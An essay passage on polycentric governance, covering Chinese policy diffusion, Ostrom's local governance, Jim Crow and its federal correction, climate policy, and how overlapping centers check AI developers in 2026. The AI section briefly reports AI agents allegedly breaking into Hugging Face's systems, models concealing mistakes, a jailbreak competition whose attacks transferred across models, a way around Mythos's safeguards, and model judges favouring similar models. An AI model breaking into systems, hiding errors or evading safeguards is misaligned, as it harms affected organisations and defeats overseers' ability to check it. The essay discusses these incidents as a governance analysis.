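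Cities with similar incomes tended to have similar policies, which is consistent with learning from places like themselves. But when a policy's local sponsor left office, the policy spread 41.6 percent more slowly. Its merits had not changed, so other cities had probably been responding in part to the sponsor's promotion. Rivalry also discouraged copying, since an official who adopted a competitor's idea might help the competitor's career. Luo and colleagues found that cities whose leaders had similar backgrounds, and so competed for the same posts, had slightly less similar policies. The average effect was tiny, but it was strongest between cities with similar economies, which had the most to learn from each other.

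Before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, inventing policies that others adopted improved a local leader's chance of promotion. Afterward it made no measurable difference to that chance, and early compliance with central policies began to improve it. The share of centrally initiated policies in a typical city's program rose from about 30 percent to 42 percent, and local versions of central policies became roughly twice as similar in wording to the originals.

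Luo and colleagues found that local initiatives to promote particular industries suited local supply chains better than central ones and did more for output, patents and exports. Centralization removed the fear of helping a rival, but by their rough calculation this gain was smaller than the loss from badly suited policies. The comparison leaves out some benefits a central government might seek, such as national security.

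China before 2013 had much local variation, but in the terms used here it was decentralized, not polycentric. The central government appointed and promoted the local officials who ran policy experiments, so it could discourage experimentation across the country by changing what it rewarded, without abolishing any local governments. The U.S. Congress could respond to a state policy it disliked by cutting grants or passing a law to override it, but it did not control the governor's career.

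### Paying for trials and judging them

There is ample evidence that local governments in both the United States and China vary their policies and copy one another. There is much less evidence that they judge results well, and even less that they correct their mistakes. Volden's study shows that success influenced what states copied, but it covers only one federal program. The main database behind DellaVigna and Kim's study does not record when a state repeals a law, because repeals are rare. In China, the government usually stops expanding a failed trial rather than openly canceling it. Perhaps most of these policies deserved to survive, but governments are unlikely to have gotten so many uncertain choices right the first time.

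A central government can help states and provinces test policies without choosing the policies itself. In the children's insurance program, Congress supplied money, which made it cheaper for each state to act, and a common definition of coverage, which made the states' results easier to compare. Neither guarantees an honest evaluation. In Wang and Yang's data on China, sites assigned by the central government were more representative than volunteers, but ministers' favoritism shows that central assignment alone is not enough. China's experience suggests that nobody whose career depends on the result should choose the sites, which could instead be drawn by lot from places of different wealth. It also suggests recording any extra money that local officials spend. The evaluators should gain nothing if the policy goes national.

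The terms of central funding also affect whether states try policies early. Posner (2010), in *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms*, traced federal programs for highways, special education and air quality to earlier state initiatives, and criticized the federal government for punishing such states more often than it rewards them. For example, a grant that pays only for newly insured people is worth less to a state that has already expanded coverage at its own expense. States that expect such terms have another reason to wait.

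## Cases in which many centers protected an error

In the essay that contains her example of three fisheries, Elinor Ostrom also listed what can go wrong when only local bodies govern. Some groups never organize, because their members have other sources of income, quarrel, lack a leader or expect outside officials to overturn their decisions. Others choose bad rules and cannot change them before the resource collapses. A local elite may make only the rule changes that benefit it, which is most dangerous where leaving is difficult. Groups may exclude people for traits unrelated to their conduct, or fight their neighbors for generations over a disputed territory. They may also lack scientific knowledge about the resource. If the resource extends beyond their territory, they have little reason to limit their use, because outsiders will take whatever they leave.

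Stagnation, another limit on her list, directly affects learning. Where natural conditions vary widely, an experiment can have severe and unexpected results, so people keep a rule that has worked tolerably well and stop looking long before they find a good one. Fear of error can therefore end the trials that her case for local government relied on.

Her remedy was to keep the local governments and add larger ones, which would protect every citizen's rights and oversee how the smaller units used their authority. The larger governments' universities and research stations would share scientific findings with the localities. "When small systems fail, there are larger systems to call upon," she wrote, and she added that the reverse is also true. This remedy works only if the larger government is willing to act. For most of the century after the American Civil War, the national government was unwilling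 to act when Black citizens in the South appealed to it.

### How the South refined disfranchisement

Constitutional amendments after the Civil War made Black Americans citizens and barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Southern states nevertheless built the Jim Crow system, which separated the races by law and kept nearly all Black citizens from voting. *Federalism and the Demise of Prescriptive Racism in the United States* (1995) dates most of this system to between 1890 and 1910.

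Southern politicians developed their voting rules in a way that resembles institutional learning. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a tax and to show that they could read or interpret a passage of it. The rules did not mention race, so they could survive a challenge under the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments. South Carolina adopted similar rules in 1895, and most other Southern states followed after the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's in 1898. Louisiana also exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, nearly all of them white. The historian C. Vann Woodward reported that the state had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. After the Court struck down such "grandfather clauses" in 1915, Southern states relied on the rules that remained legal.

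These politicians varied the rules, copied those that survived in court and dropped the others. The process served an unjust purpose well, and the new rules took the vote away from the people most likely to object. A polycentric order can therefore learn to do harm more effectively if the people harmed have no part in judging the results.

Mickey's *Paths Out of Dixie* describes the Southern states from the 1890s to the early 1970s as pockets of authoritarian rule that a federal democracy sustained. He argues that conservative Democrats established them to protect their own careers and their clients' interests. The national government helped sustain them partly through how it allocated seats in Congress. Before the Civil War, the Constitution counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one for this purpose. Afterward it counted Black residents in full, and Congress never enforced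 the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty for states that kept men from voting. White Southern voters thus gained representation from the Black residents they excluded.

The eleven states of the old Confederacy held only about 23 percent of Senate seats (Kössler 2025, *US Federalism and the North-South Conflict*), so they needed allies elsewhere. But one-party rule kept their members in office for decades, and Congress gave committee chairs to those who had served longest. Until the 1960s, Southerners controlled most committees in the House of Representatives, including the one that decided which bills came to a vote. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and all three failed in the Senate. Overlapping jurisdiction gave the federal government authority over Mississippi, but it also let Mississippi's politicians help decide whether to use that authority.

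### Courts, money, migration and protest

Judges could act without the consent of Southern politicians. In 1944 the Supreme Court outlawed primary elections open only to white voters, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it declared segregated public schools unconstitutional. Enforcement was slow because several thousand school districts ran Southern schools, and each could wait to be sued. According to the Civil Rights Project's *Brown at 60* (2014), 99 percent of Black students in the South were still in completely segregated schools nine years after *Brown*, and most districts had done nothing.

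Congress then gave federal officials better tools. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in any school district that took federal money (Frankenberg, Siegel‐Hawley and colleagues, *Southern Schools*). Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2010) found in *Paying for Progress* that districts with more federal money per pupil at risk in 1966 were more likely to desegregate just enough to keep their grants. Later court orders did more to bring Black and white children into the same schools. The threat of losing money was a weak remedy, but it reached thousands of districts without a separate lawsuit against each one.

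Migration changed the incentives of politicians outside the South. Between 1940 and 1970, more than 4 million Black Americans moved from the South to the North and West, where they could vote. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, studied how their arrival affected politics. Because migrants might have chosen counties that were already becoming more liberal, the economists predicted each county's arrivals from which Southern states its earlier Black residents had come from and how many people were leaving each of those states.

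When a county's Black share of the population rose by one percentage point, the Democratic share of its vote for Congress rose by 1.8 points. Northern Democrats were by then more favorable to civil rights than Republicans, although Southern Democrats defended segregation. The newcomers could not have produced the whole increase even if all of them had immediately voted Democratic, so some existing residents must have changed their votes. Local newspapers in counties with more arrivals were more likely to report lynchings in the South. Members of Congress from the affected districts were more likely to sign petitions to force civil rights bills out of committee, though the two parties also grew further apart on race.

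Exit worked here because of overlapping jurisdiction. If Illinois and Mississippi had been separate countries, the migrants would have escaped Mississippi's government but gained no power over it. Moving to Chicago gave them a vote in elections for Congress, which could pass laws that bound Mississippi.

Most Black Southerners stayed, and many of them joined the protests that made segregation harder for the rest of the country to ignore. Black churches and colleges supplied the organizations they needed, which white officials did not control. When Alabama's courts barred the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from the state between 1956 and 1964, ministers carried on much of its work. Martin Luther King Jr. said the 1965 Selma campaign was meant to rouse the federal government. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer, 75 years after Mississippi adopted its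 constitution.

Even then, correction was slow and partly temporary. The economic historian Gavin Wright notes that raising the number of Black officeholders took extensive litigation, because white politicians found ways to dilute Black votes. The Civil Rights Project's *The Unfinished Battle for Integration in a Multiracial America* reports that the share of Southern Black students in majority-white schools peaked at 43 percent in the 1980s. After the Supreme Court told lower courts in 1991 to end desegregation plans, the share fell to about 16 percent by 2021.

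Local boundaries protected segregation outside the South too. Calderon and colleagues found that white residents of counties with more segregated housing were more likely both to support civil rights and to create additional school districts, possibly to avoid sharing schools with Black newcomers. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to let a judge combine Detroit's schools with those of its suburbs, which made district boundaries an effective barrier to desegregation. The many small governments that the Ostroms defended in metropolitan areas could therefore let people support federal civil rights legislation while avoiding integration in their own schools.

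### Riker's charge and the reply

The political scientist William Riker ended his 1964 book *Federalism* by writing that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism." The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H* (2022) reports that he softened this judgment after the civil rights reforms. In 1969 he argued that federalism makes very little difference to how people are governed, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim.

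Defenders of polycentric government can reply that a state like Mississippi was monocentric within its borders. One party, chosen by a white electorate, filled its many offices much as a single boss would have. On this view, the error persisted in the South because each state lacked independent centers, and the overlapping centers outside eventually helped to correct it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Federalism Tainted by Slavery and Jim Crow?*, a post on an American law blog, makes the bolder reply that a single national policy on race between about 1880 and 1940 would probably have been worse for Black Americans. White Southerners cared more about maintaining segregation than white Northerners cared about ending it, so a national compromise would have spread restrictions northward. The post's best evidence is that, where the federal government already had full control, Congress allowed segregation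 in the District of Columbia and Woodrow Wilson's administration segregated the civil service. Without Northern states where they could vote, Black citizens would have had nowhere to gain the political power that later helped to pass the civil rights laws.

This argument is persuasive about those decades, but it takes the national government's racial policies as given. Southern members had so much influence in Congress partly because their states had been free to disfranchise Black voters. If the national government had enforced voting rights in 1890, the later Congress would have had different members. The post also concedes that states' rights did obstruct federal protection from roughly 1860 to 1880 and from 1940 to 1970. Riker's charge fits those two periods best, because the national government was then more willing than the Southern states to protect Black citizens.

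Vincent Ostrom replied to Riker in a 1973 article. According to a summary in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Flashback Friday*, he argued that overlap and competition make a difference but accepted that federal systems are prone to stalemate and conflict. In the South, stalemate benefited those who already held power.

### One atmosphere

Nobody can escape climate change by moving, the way oppressed Southerners could move to Chicago. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, so countries have an incentive to let others act, just as the ten cities that shared an air basin did.

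Elinor Ostrom addressed this problem in a 2009 paper for the World Bank and in her 2010 article on polycentric systems and global environmental change. She argued against waiting for a global treaty, because households, cities and states already had reasons to act. Insulation cuts heating bills, for example, and less traffic means cleaner air. Many governments acting at once could test different methods and build the trust that larger agreements need. She also warned that firms might move their emissions to places with weaker rules, certifiers might approve projects that did not reduce emissions, and some governments would leave the effort to others.

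Local benefits can justify many emissions cuts, but not all that are worth making. Suppose that avoiding a ton of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of climate damage worldwide, including $4 (2 percent) in that country. If the measure also brings the country $60 in benefits from cleaner air, it gains by acting alone. If cleaner air is worth only $20, the country would lose $26 by acting and will probably do nothing, although the world would be $170 better off if it acted.

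The Paris Agreement of 2015 resembles Ostrom's proposal, since each country sets its own target under common reporting rules. Cities and regions have also acted. In a 2013 survey, Vanesa Castán Broto and Harriet Bulkeley counted 627 climate experiments in 100 cities. But in a 2019 review, *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, Morrison, Adger and colleagues found that researchers had paid less attention to learning than to cooperation, and had rarely evaluated what polycentric arrangements achieve. The number of experiments is therefore little evidence of whether governments learned from them. Recorded problems include free-riding, gridlock and policies that nobody carries out.

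The Global Carbon Project estimates that global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by roughly a fifth between 2009 and 2025, from about 32 billion tons a year to about 38 billion. Policy has improved even so. The United Nations Environment Programme reported in 2023 that existing policies would put greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 about 3 percent above their 2015 level, compared with 16 percent under the policies in place when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. In 2025 it estimated that current policies would still lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, well beyond the agreement's limit. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

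Solar power is the best example of learning in this record. Germany paid high prices for solar electricity in the 2000s, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Germany's early buyers had in effect paid for a trial that everyone else could copy. Other countries then built solar plants because they were cheap, without needing to trust one another. Many centers can spread a discovery that benefits each adopter, but they are much worse at sharing out losses. When a profitable coal mine closes, its owners and workers lose, no matter how many other countries have already closed theirs.

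### Independent on paper

Nearly 200 governments take part in the climate negotiations, but China, the United States, India and the European Union produce about 60 percent of fossil carbon dioxide emissions. A mayor who promises clean electricity usually has no authority over the power plants. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017) complained in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* that most accounts of polycentric climate action pay little attention to such differences in power.

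In their 2019 review, Morrison and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design is formal authority to make laws, levy taxes and distribute money. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who interpret the rules and carry them out, or who may quietly decline to. Framing power is influence over what others see as the problem, and lobbyists and newspapers may have more of it than ministers.

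On paper, Australia's national government protects the Great Barrier Reef by law, the state of Queensland shares the task, and the reef's World Heritage status brings in an international body. According to Morrison and colleagues, officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying the rules to new threats. Meanwhile, industry groups, politicians and parts of the press built public support for repealing laws, such as those on land-clearing, by portraying regulation as an obstacle to economic growth. An interest that can influence both officials and public debate does not need to control each government separately.

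Having many centers can hide the influence of a few participants, since each center can blame another for the result. Two systems may have the same number of centers on an organization chart, while in one of them a few participants make most of the decisions. Counting agencies does not reveal this difference, so researchers have to interview officials and trace money and staff over several years.

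Less powerful groups can use the same openings as powerful ones. Under a United Nations scheme that pays developing countries to preserve forests, local elites and foreign carbon traders have bypassed safeguards for Indigenous communities and taken some of the benefits. But Morrison and colleagues also describe local organizations that used the scheme to win more secure land rights for those communities. These examples illustrate the three kinds of power but don't show how common each pattern is.

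### When another center can overrule

Segregation began to give way when its victims could reach officials whose jobs did not depend on segregationists and who could act without segregationists' consent. Federal judges met both conditions before Congress did. Publicity also helped, as did grants that made resistance expensive for many districts at once. When a remedy needed the agreement of people who benefited from segregation, as it long did in the Senate, overlap mostly gave them another place to block it. Schools later resegregated, which suggests that the outside center also has to stay involved.

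Climate governance lacks most of these conditions. Neither people in low-lying island states nor future generations can vote in the countries that emit the most. Vanuatu led a campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which held in 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate. But the opinion is not binding, and the court cannot cut off anyone's funds. The closest equivalent to the American school grants may be the European Union's border charge on imports such as steel and cement, which took effect in 2026 and is based on the emissions from making them. The charge gives foreign producers a reason to cut emissions even if their governments have not agreed to it. China and India object that a rich market is setting the terms for poorer countries.

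A center strong enough to correct others can also force them to take part in its own errors. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials and citizens in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Several Northern legislatures passed laws to obstruct the act, and Wisconsin's supreme court declared it unconstitutional in 1854. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Wisconsin ruling five years later. In this dispute, opponents of slavery invoked states' rights against a national government that was in error.

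## How far the present AI order is polycentric

In the dispute over fugitive slaves, each side could turn to a government or court with some authority over the other. Many organizations now build, supply or regulate advanced AI, but most have no such authority over one another. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the developers with a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop advanced models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Each company decides what to train and whom to sell to, but cannot order a rival to halt a dangerous project or publish a test result. Governments and courts can, and suppliers and investors can apply pressure by withholding chips or money.

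Rival developers help people learn by giving them products to compare and an alternative when one disappoints. Someone a company has injured also needs a center of decision with authority over that company. Vincent Ostrom's four preconditions cover both needs. They concern markets, courts, constitutional rules and party competition, and AI in late 2026 meets them unevenly.

### Markets: many developers, few suppliers

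The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If all the leaders sped up that much and their followers stayed seven months behind, the gap in ability would double.

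DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. This gives customers some redundancy, because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. But developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes, so a dangerous one can't be recalled. One developer's mistake can therefore spread everywhere, as the crab did after a single fishery authority let it in. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

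AI has far fewer hardware suppliers than developers. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's designs provided much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that the United States had roughly 75 percent of their computing power and China 15 percent. Companies' share of the total had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so the true shares may be quite different.

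The same company is also often another's supplier, investor and rival. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and build models that compete with it. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A supplier like this knows a great deal about its customer and could cut it off, but would lose money by doing so.

Customers can leave an AI company more easily than residents can leave a water district, but one departure puts little pressure on a company with hundreds of millions of users, as the model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues implies. Customers also lack some of the information they need to choose well. A hospital can learn from the price what it costs to run a model, but not how often the model conceals a mistake. Similarly, Lakewood's price for a patrol car did not show whether patrols reduced crime.

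### Courts: independent, but often late

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on October 14. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. In November, California sued because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

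These suits are good evidence of overlapping jurisdiction. A state attorney general can sue without federal permission, and if one state drops its case, another can continue. Courts can also compel a company to hand over internal documents, which an outside evaluator cannot do. But the suits came only after the alleged harm, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the parties settle, much of the evidence may remain secret.

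Judges have also restrained the federal government. After a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, the Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge in California blocked the designation in March 2026, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. The Center for American Progress reported that the dispute was still going on that summer.

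The courts have less power over export controls, the rules that limit what companies may sell or transfer to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, but that is harder than challenging most regulators. The government used export controls in its most forceful action against an AI developer so far.

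### General rules and an order to one company

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so, because the president cited no statute that would allow it.

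Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from public access. A company that cannot check every user's nationality presumably has no other way to comply. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

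OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it instead released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. OpenAI complied without an order, but it had just seen how an order could affect another company.

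Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls this licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share their models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). His organization opposes the administration, but his case is persuasive because it rests largely on public actions and OpenAI's own statements.

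The government may have had good reason to act, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Conner concedes that another administration might have done the same. The stronger objection is to how the government made the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold, and had apparently acted on Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon may have been right about the danger, and its report shows that a supplier can act as a check. But Amazon is also a competitor, so officials have good reason to publish the grounds for their decisions.

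The withdrawal was also a poor policy experiment, because other developers could see that the government had stopped a release and then allowed it, but not what evidence would have changed either decision. It was easier for them to learn to ask permission than to learn which safeguards were inadequate.

States and foreign governments at least have rules that developers can read. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. In December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to discourage such laws. The law firm DWT (2025) described its aim as preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, explained that the order directed White House advisers to seek a uniform federal framework from Congress, within stated limits. An executive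 order alone cannot repeal a state law. In the summer of 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to begin work on a framework for advanced models. The suits against OpenAI show that states remained active that fall. The states have real authority, but Congress could take much of it away.

Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and developers of the most capable models have additional safety duties. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules by demanding information, fining a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and restricting a model's sale in Europe. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply that month too. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until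 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

China requires AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator. Since September 2025 it has also required labels on AI-generated content. The regulator and the courts both answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese developer that loses a dispute with the regulator has no independent body to appeal to. Chinese companies add developers outside Washington's control to the global AI order, but they operate in a monocentric order at home.

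Officials complain about overlapping international AI rules much as American reformers once complained about overlapping suburban governments. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft study that sorts policy instruments into layers, from general principles to technical standards. The study counted eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. Participants in a discussion of the study did not think the number of layers was a problem, though some argued that reconciling overlapping requirements burdens small organizations and public bodies most. They also warned that harmonizing the rules could reduce them to the lowest common standard, and wanted jurisdictions to remain free to set higher standards and share evidence of what works.

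Polycentric orders can tolerate this kind of variety. The more serious international problem is that few of these instruments bind powerful states. No enforceable rule on advanced AI binds both the United States and China, and neither country accepts a third party's judgment on whether one of its models endangers the other. Without such shared rules, AI governance has many centers of decision but is only beginning to form a polycentric order.

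### Elections and campaign money

Unlike China, the United States and the European Union have contested elections, and their state and national governments can belong to different parties. But American campaigns are expensive, which in Ostrom's account is how party bosses were able to gain power. A political fund called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Rival donors are less dangerous than a single boss, but people without a stake in an AI company cannot match their spending.

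The unpublished federal framework creates a further risk. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which a president gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the opposition. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but voters might not find out if it did, as long as the rules for choosing "trusted partners" are secret.

### Who can see inside the companies

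The four preconditions do not require anyone to measure what a policy achieves. In AI, the developers hold most of the evidence, and they have recently begun to let some outsiders examine it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, with exceptions it identified, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A common assessor can compare companies, much as identical meters would let water districts compare their savings.

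Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that the company cannot veto the team's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that it can still require redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors of its own: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

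| Assessor and company | Access | Publication | Company's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, including whether redactions affected the findings | Can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, including the limits of the work | Can request redactions and decline to confirm what employees said |
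| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and records | One report, on released models only | Approves staff, decides on access and can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes independently | Agrees the scope and can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Selected findings as the work proceeds | Its researchers are the main audience |

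Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. For example, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee told Apollo, but it cannot publish that information without establishing it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under these terms, readers can learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

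Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. The complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI parent foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of the same organization. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

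An objection to all these arrangements is that they depend on the company's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

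Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish a conclusion, but it cannot stop a release or fine anyone, so it is not a center of decision over Anthropic. But its record gives some reason to trust its judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator too close to Anthropic would have been less likely to say so publicly.

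METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much can stay secret even with this access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. A British House of Commons committee then asked to see the full report, but White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated December 4. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

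Unlike Polanyi's jigsaw helpers, most researchers cannot see this evidence, and the one outside group that can see it may describe only some of it. More readers would have been especially useful here. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so it is premature to speak of auditors verifying safety.

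Anthropic still has a serious reason for secrecy. If it published how its models speed up research, rivals could use the information to go faster without learning anything about safety. In the water districts, everyone gained when a neighbor copied a success, but an AI document that helps one reader judge a danger may help another reproduce it. This risk justifies withholding some technical details from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a legislature that can agree to keep them confidential.

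Outsiders have even less influence over which problems the companies choose. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous ones as a benchmark, because mathematicians solve problems to understand mathematics. Polanyi expected scientific opinion to guide the choice of problems through appointments, grants and journals. An AI company pays its own researchers and can announce results without a journal, so it can ignore even a profession's most eminent members.

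### Different companies, similar mistakes

Having several AI developers helps less if their models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

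The 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that they fail together. It also doesn't show whether models are becoming more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that removes the agreement expected simply because both models are usually right. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. A model acting as a judge also gave higher scores to models that resembled it, which is a problem for any company that uses one model to check another.

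Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a scale that compares meanings, the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. One request asked for a metaphor about time, and most of the 1,250 responses were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". People might also repeat the same few metaphors, so the result needs a human comparison. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's.

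These studies used models that are now old, so their exact figures may not apply to the models of late 2026. But the likely causes remain. Developers still train on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output.

Shared mistakes matter most when one office is supposed to correct another. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to summarize medical files, and the model misses the sentence that would have qualified a woman for support. Her lawyer checks the file with a second company's model, and the appeals tribunal uses a third. If all three models tend to miss that kind of sentence, three reviews protect her little more than one would. She would have been safer if the agency, her lawyer or the tribunal had read the file without a model. Similarly, a job applicant whose résumé is misread by one model may be rejected by every employer that uses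 a similar one.

Attackers can exploit these similarities. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 models into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Someone who finds wording that misleads a bank's model may therefore be able to mislead the regulator's model with the same wording.

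Institutions can also fail together because they share a supplier. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, though rival companies run them. The export-control letter of June 2026 had a similar effect on everyone who depended on Fable. A court and a law firm that had each chosen Fable would have lost access on the same day, for a reason unrelated to their work.

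GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol often disagreed about exploiting members in the comparison by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, even though they come from the same developer. Models can therefore share many factual errors and still behave differently when they have power over others. An agency that wants a real second opinion would have to test for such differences on its own kind of work, because it can't infer them from who developed the models.

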